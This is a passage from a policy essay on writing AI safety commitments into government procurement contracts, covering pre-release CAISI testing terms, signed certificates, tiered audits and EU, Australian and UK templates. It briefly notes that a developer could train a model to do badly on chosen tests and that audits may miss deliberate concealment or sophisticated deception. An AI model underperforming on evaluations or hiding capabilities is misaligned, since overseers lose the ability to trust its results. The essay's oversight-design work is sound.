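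She also objects that the parties make these rules without a public process. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their February agreement in a few days, and Altman later admitted it was "rushed".

She also objects that contract remedies usually arrive too late. If the Pentagon and a developer disagree about whether a use is lawful, the Pentagon acts on its own view, and the developer may receive money months or years later. That is a poor remedy for an unlawful search or a mistaken strike. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions.

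Her examples mostly concern limits on the government. Officials are less likely to interpret a contract's terms too generously when the duty falls on the developer, because they are then checking another party's conduct instead of their own. But her points about narrow coverage and inconsistent terms also apply to safety duties. Two agencies could buy the same model and require different tests, or one could require tests and the other none.

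Goussac and Boulanin are more hopeful about military purchasing. Several governments, including the United States and Britain, have adopted broad principles for military AI, such as reliability and human responsibility. When officials buy a system, they have to turn those principles into requirements that a supplier can meet and a tester can check. Many decisions about a system's design, training and human oversight are also hard to change later. Goussac and Boulanin argue that purchasing can put the principles into practice, but "only if deliberately structured to do so".

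They recommend that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, testing methods and required documents. This would partly address Tillipman's complaint about inconsistent private deals, since every bidder would see the same requirements and the public could criticise them. Such criticism helped change GSA's AI clause, although contractors had more influence over the final text than the public did.

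Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, makes a more detailed proposal in *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute. The institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, publishes such essays without endorsing them. She would exclude any product that cannot meet specific tests based on the laws of war. Products that passed would earn extra credit for qualities such as being easy to audit. After the sale, the supplier would have to accept a new legal review whenever its system changed significantly, and make any changes the review called for.

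Her approach deals better with the problem of remedies coming late, because an agency that rejects an unsafe product before signing does not have to prove damages afterwards. Its repeated reviews would also suit AI models, which developers update often. But an agency would need enough bargaining power to insist on these reviews, and Goussac and Boulanin warn that close cooperation with suppliers can let companies shape what the military asks for.

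Allenhöfer also answers the objection that contracts reach too few companies. If several large military buyers set similar criteria, she expects manufacturers to apply them to all their products. She compares this to the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because a single standard is simpler. Her argument seems plausible for a company that sells mainly to armed forces, but less convincing for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose Pentagon awards were worth a fraction of 1% of their recent sales. Such developers would probably apply a cheap test to the products they sell to every customer, but would probably not delay all those products if the delay were costly.

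Allenhöfer and Tillipman both see limits to what contracts can do. Allenhöfer accepts that only regulation can set durable, uniform standards. She sees government purchasing as a temporary measure until binding rules exist, and as a way to add detail to them afterwards. She and Tillipman disagree mainly about how much to rely on purchasing before those rules exist.

Both proposals for better purchasing also assume that the buyer wants safer systems. A government can use the same contracting powers to require careful testing or to discourage it. Goussac and Boulanin cite Hegseth's January strategy as an example of the pressure to buy AI faster. They also say that governments cannot rely on suppliers' assurances alone and must either keep their own experts or use trusted outside evaluators. The Pentagon's proposal to cut its testing office's budget by two-thirds would make that harder.

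## Rewriting a voluntary commitment as a contract term

Suppose a developer has publicly promised, "We test our most capable models with government before release." The developer can decide for itself which models are "most capable" and what counts as a test or a release.

Suppose the developer is also negotiating a one-year, $12 million contract to supply an agency with a model, and is willing to write its promise into it. Its willingness matters because the promise also covers models the agency isn't buying, and the government would struggle to impose such a term on every supplier. The agency would have to arrange the testing with CAISI separately because CAISI would not be a party to the contract.

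### Models, access and results

The first three parts of the term set out what the developer has to do:

| Part | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "The Developer's most capable models." | "Every model supplied under this contract, and any other model that scores at least 5 points higher than the last model CAISI tested on any test in Annex A." |
| Access and timing | "The Developer will provide early access where practicable." | "For at least 30 days before release, the Developer gives CAISI unlimited use of the model, both with and without its safeguards. Release means first use by anyone outside the Developer." |
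| Response to results | "The Developer will take CAISI's findings into account." | "The Developer answers every finding in writing before release. If CAISI rates a finding as serious under Annex B, the Developer waits up to 15 more days." |

A fixed threshold would go out of date as models improved, so the draft compares each model with the last one CAISI tested. CAISI should choose the tests in Annex A and be able to replace them, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them.

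*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the version without safeguards shows the worst that could happen if they failed, and that the normal version shows how easily a user could get around them.

Annex B has to define "serious" in a way that someone can check. For example, a finding could count as serious if people without scientific training completed twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory task with the model as without it. CAISI would still have to use judgment to choose the task, but both sides would know beforehand what result would delay a release.

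### Proof and consequences

The other five parts make it possible to prove a breach and respond to it:

| Part | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Record | "The Developer will keep appropriate records." | "The Developer logs each version's digital fingerprint, the dates and type of CAISI's access, and its answers to findings. The agency may inspect the log on 5 days' notice." |
| Certificate | "The Developer confirms that it follows its safety commitments." | "With each model, a named executive signs this statement: 'CAISI had access to version __, with and without safeguards, from __ to __.' CAISI confirms the dates." |
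| Changes to the term | "The parties may update this clause as technology develops." | "Only the contracting officer may change or waive this clause, in writing and with reasons. Accepting a model without a certificate does not waive it." |
| Breach | "The agency reserves all its rights." | "If a certificate is missing, the agency may refuse the model, keep the previous version and withhold 20% of each monthly payment. The Developer owes $400,000 for each missed test." |
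| Publication | "The parties may publish information where appropriate." | "Within 30 days of release, the agency publishes the dates of CAISI's access, any waiver, and whether the Developer answered every finding." |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so the agency can check that it has received the version CAISI tested. This is harder when the model stays on the developer's servers, because someone would have to check the fingerprint there or compare the model's answers with those CAISI recorded.

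Because the certificate states facts about the past, a false one could support a fraud case. With CAISI's confirmation, the agency does not have to rely on the developer's word for the dates.

The sentence about accepting a model protects the agency if it tolerates one missed test. The protection is incomplete, because courts sometimes find that a party's conduct has waived even a sentence like this.

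The $400,000 is meant to cover the cost of replacing a missed test. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the simplest kind of outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so the agency could defend the figure as a reasonable estimate of its loss. But Anthropic took in $400,000 about every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a leading developer, having a model refused and the missed test publicly recorded would probably matter more than the money.

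### Four hard cases

The draft covers "every model supplied", so a developer that updated its model every week would owe CAISI a new 30-day test each time. The parties could instead apply the 5-point rule to updates, comparing each one with the last tested version. If each update raised a score by one point, the fifth would need a test, and the developer could keep selling the fourth in the meantime. If each update were compared only with the previous week's version, these one-point gains would never trigger a test.

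Scores alone would miss some important changes. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can make the same model riskier by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter, so the term should also require a test after either change. It should let the developer release an urgent security fix immediately, as long as CAISI gets access the same day.

Under the draft, a model that only the developer's staff use is never "released", so CAISI might never see it. But someone could still steal the model, or it could cause harm while working on the company's own systems. The parties could redefine release as first use by a customer or by staff outside the team that built the model. That team could then continue its research, but the developer could not give the model to its other engineers before the test.

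A developer might refuse to give CAISI access to a model before other staff start using it, because waiting would slow its own work. As a fallback, it could give CAISI access within 30 days after those staff started using the model. The agency would also have trouble discovering an internal model that the developer did not disclose. An executive could certify that no other covered models existed, but checking this would take a much deeper audit than most companies have accepted.

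If CAISI has not finished testing after 30 days, the draft lets the developer release the model anyway. Making the developer wait until CAISI finished would be worse, because a staff shortage at CAISI could then block a release indefinitely.

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a proposal by a former Google DeepMind employee, would give an internal body ten business days to review a sensitive contract, with one extension of up to ten more. If the body raised no objection in that time, the contract could go ahead. A similar rule would be useful for CAISI, which could have one 15-day extension if it gave written reasons. After that, the developer could release the model with a certificate saying that CAISI had full access but did not finish testing. CAISI would not be in breach, and the public would learn that the government needed more testers.

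The review period in that proposal starts when the reviewers confirm that they have all the documents. CAISI's 30 days should similarly start when it confirms that its access works, or two days after the developer provides access if CAISI has not replied by then. Otherwise either side could manipulate the start date.

Suppose CAISI concludes that a model gives serious help with making a pathogen, and the developer disputes the finding, saying that the same information is in textbooks. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a company correct factual errors, recording its objections, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration without delaying the audit much.

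The draft already has a 15-day wait after a serious finding. The developer could use the first five days to object, and an expert both sides chose in advance could use the other ten to decide whether the finding met the definition in Annex B. With CAISI's extension, the delay could last at most 60 days.

If the expert agreed with CAISI, the agency could refuse the model, but the developer could still release it to other customers after the wait. A stricter term would forbid any release until CAISI had retested the model and found the problem fixed. That would protect more people, but it would give CAISI a veto over the release, and few developers would accept that for a $12 million contract.

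### Writing a promise about outside audits

A promise that "independent experts will audit our safety practices" has a different weakness, because an audit can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to permanent monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels:

| Level | Time and access | What an audit can establish | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, using several versions of one system | Standard tests did not reveal a dangerous ability | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
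| 2. Moderate | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the models' inner workings | The company followed its own release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside those cases, and deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The company had no large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
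| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company complied, even if it had strong reasons to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The right audit level depends on the promise. A level 1 audit could support a claim that a particular model did not show a dangerous ability in testing. But an auditor would need level 2 to confirm that the company had followed its own safety rules before a launch, and level 3 to look for a secret internal model. The White House Accord does not specify a level, so its signatories could choose level 1.

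Level 1 audits were already possible when Brundage and colleagues published their paper in January 2026. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits. They call their levels "preliminary sketches", so a contract should describe the access and methods it requires instead of just naming a level.

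A strong version of the promise might read:

> "Each year, an independent auditor approved by the agency examines the Developer's safety practices, using the access and methods in Annex C. The auditor chooses its own tests. It sends its full report to the agency and the Developer's board on the same day. If the Developer refuses access, the auditor says so in its report and gives no favourable conclusion on the matters affected."

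Under this wording the government would see the full report, which the Accord does not require. The developer could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

The term should also specify when an audit's conclusions expire, because a new model or a weaker filter can make them out of date within days. The auditor's fee should not depend on the result. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, includes this rule, but Brundage and colleagues warn that it is not enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company.

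### What existing models supply

Public buyers can take some of these terms from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a voluntary template for systems in the EU's "high-risk" category. It has the strongest audit terms of the templates compared here. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any "substantial modification", and the supplier must provide information, staff for interviews and access to its premises. If the supplier doesn't fix a problem by a reasonable deadline set by the buyer, it is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions.

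The clauses also divide audit costs sensibly. The buyer pays for any outside auditor and reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, but it doesn't have to reimburse the supplier if the audit reveals a breach.

The European testing terms are weaker. The supplier must test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance, but the supplier itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and reassesses the system after a substantial modification. The tests cover the buyer's intended use and foreseeable misuse, so they might not reveal that an office chatbot could help someone make a weapon. The clauses do not provide for government testing or delay sales to other buyers.

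A lighter version exists for other AI systems. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases to fall under this lighter version, which would leave the stronger terms largely unused.

Australia published its first AI model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to AGS's *Legal update no. 327* (2025), and later released a full contract for AI that runs in the cloud. That contract, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, gives the buyer more control over changes than GSA's clause. GSA's contractors can weaken a safeguard and report it within seven days. Under the Australian template, a seller needs written approval before any change that would take the underlying model outside the buyer's requirements. If those requirements included a particular safeguard, the seller would need approval to remove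 it.

The Digital Transformation Agency also requires a "circuit breaker" that lets the buyer stop the system immediately. Sellers of off-the-shelf systems must report even suspected AI incidents. One optional version of the testing terms lets the buyer withdraw after the tests without proving that the system failed, which avoids a dispute over what counts as a serious problem.

An agency should check the template before copying it. In the terms for off-the-shelf systems, the provision that lets the buyer approve a model change refers to clause 44, which is in a separate set of terms that those buyers are instructed to delete. The template also covers only what the seller supplies to the buyer, so it gives the government no access to the seller's internal models and no influence over public releases.

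Britain's main contribution is requiring public bodies to publish how they measure and rate suppliers' performance. Under the *Procurement Act 2023*, a public body must generally set at least three key performance indicators, or measures of the supplier's performance, before signing a contract worth more than £5 million, and it must publish them. According to the British government's *Guidance: Key Performance Indicators* (2025), the body must then assess the supplier at least once a year and publish ratings, from "good" to "inadequate", for the three most important measures. Poor performance can be a reason to exclude a supplier from later contracts.

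For one of these measures, a department could use the share of new models that AISI received at least 30 days before release. If the developer released four models and gave AISI the full 30 days with three of them, it would score 75% against a target of 100%. The public would learn that the developer had missed the target without seeing any findings that would be dangerous to publish.

However, the Act lets each public body choose its own indicators, so a department could measure only how often a chatbot was available. A body can also set no indicators if it thinks they are unsuitable, and the guidance gives off-the-shelf goods as a possible example. The rule does not apply to AISI's memoranda with developers, because they are not purchases.

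The red-line proposal mostly restricts the government. Its first standard requires a person to exercise real control over each use of force. Its second bars agencies from using the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless the agency has already identified those people as subjects of investigation. The proposal allows exceptions, including some for armed conflict. The company would require its partners to impose these limits on their own customers, and a neutral auditor would check compliance. If an agency insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal advice behind the intended uses.

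The company would also keep the ability to suspend its AI within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a violation. It could then enforce the limits without going to court, but after the D.C. Circuit's decision on Anthropic, the Pentagon could call this ability a supply chain risk. That argument would be weaker if the Pentagon had agreed to it in the contract.

The company's leaders could overrule the proposed review body's objection to a contract, but they would have to explain why in writing, and AI staff would learn each year how often this had happened. Similarly, a testing term could require a developer to publish how many models it released despite a serious finding. The proposal does not require developers to test models before release, so it would complement a testing term but could not replace one.

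### What to ask for first

An official should first ask for the signed certificate for each version the agency buys. Campaigners usually cannot enforce the contract, so they should first ask the government to publish the dates on those certificates.

The certificate would be a small burden for a developer that already works with CAISI. It concerns the product the agency is buying, so it is also among the easiest terms to defend legally. A contracting officer can check whether it is missing without knowing anything about biology or hacking. If the agency consistently refuses models without a certificate, its refusals will help show in any fraud case that the certificate was material.

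Fixed waiting periods, outside audits and access to internal models would do more for safety, but they would burden developers more. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. An official can still ask for more than the minimum. The red-line proposal deliberately includes less important terms that can be given up in negotiations. In the testing contract, the $400,000 charge would be a good one to concede, since it would barely affect a large developer.

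A certificate does not prove that a test was thorough, since a developer could truthfully certify that CAISI had a model for only two days. But publishing that fact would give officials and campaigners a specific reason to demand 30 days in the next contract.
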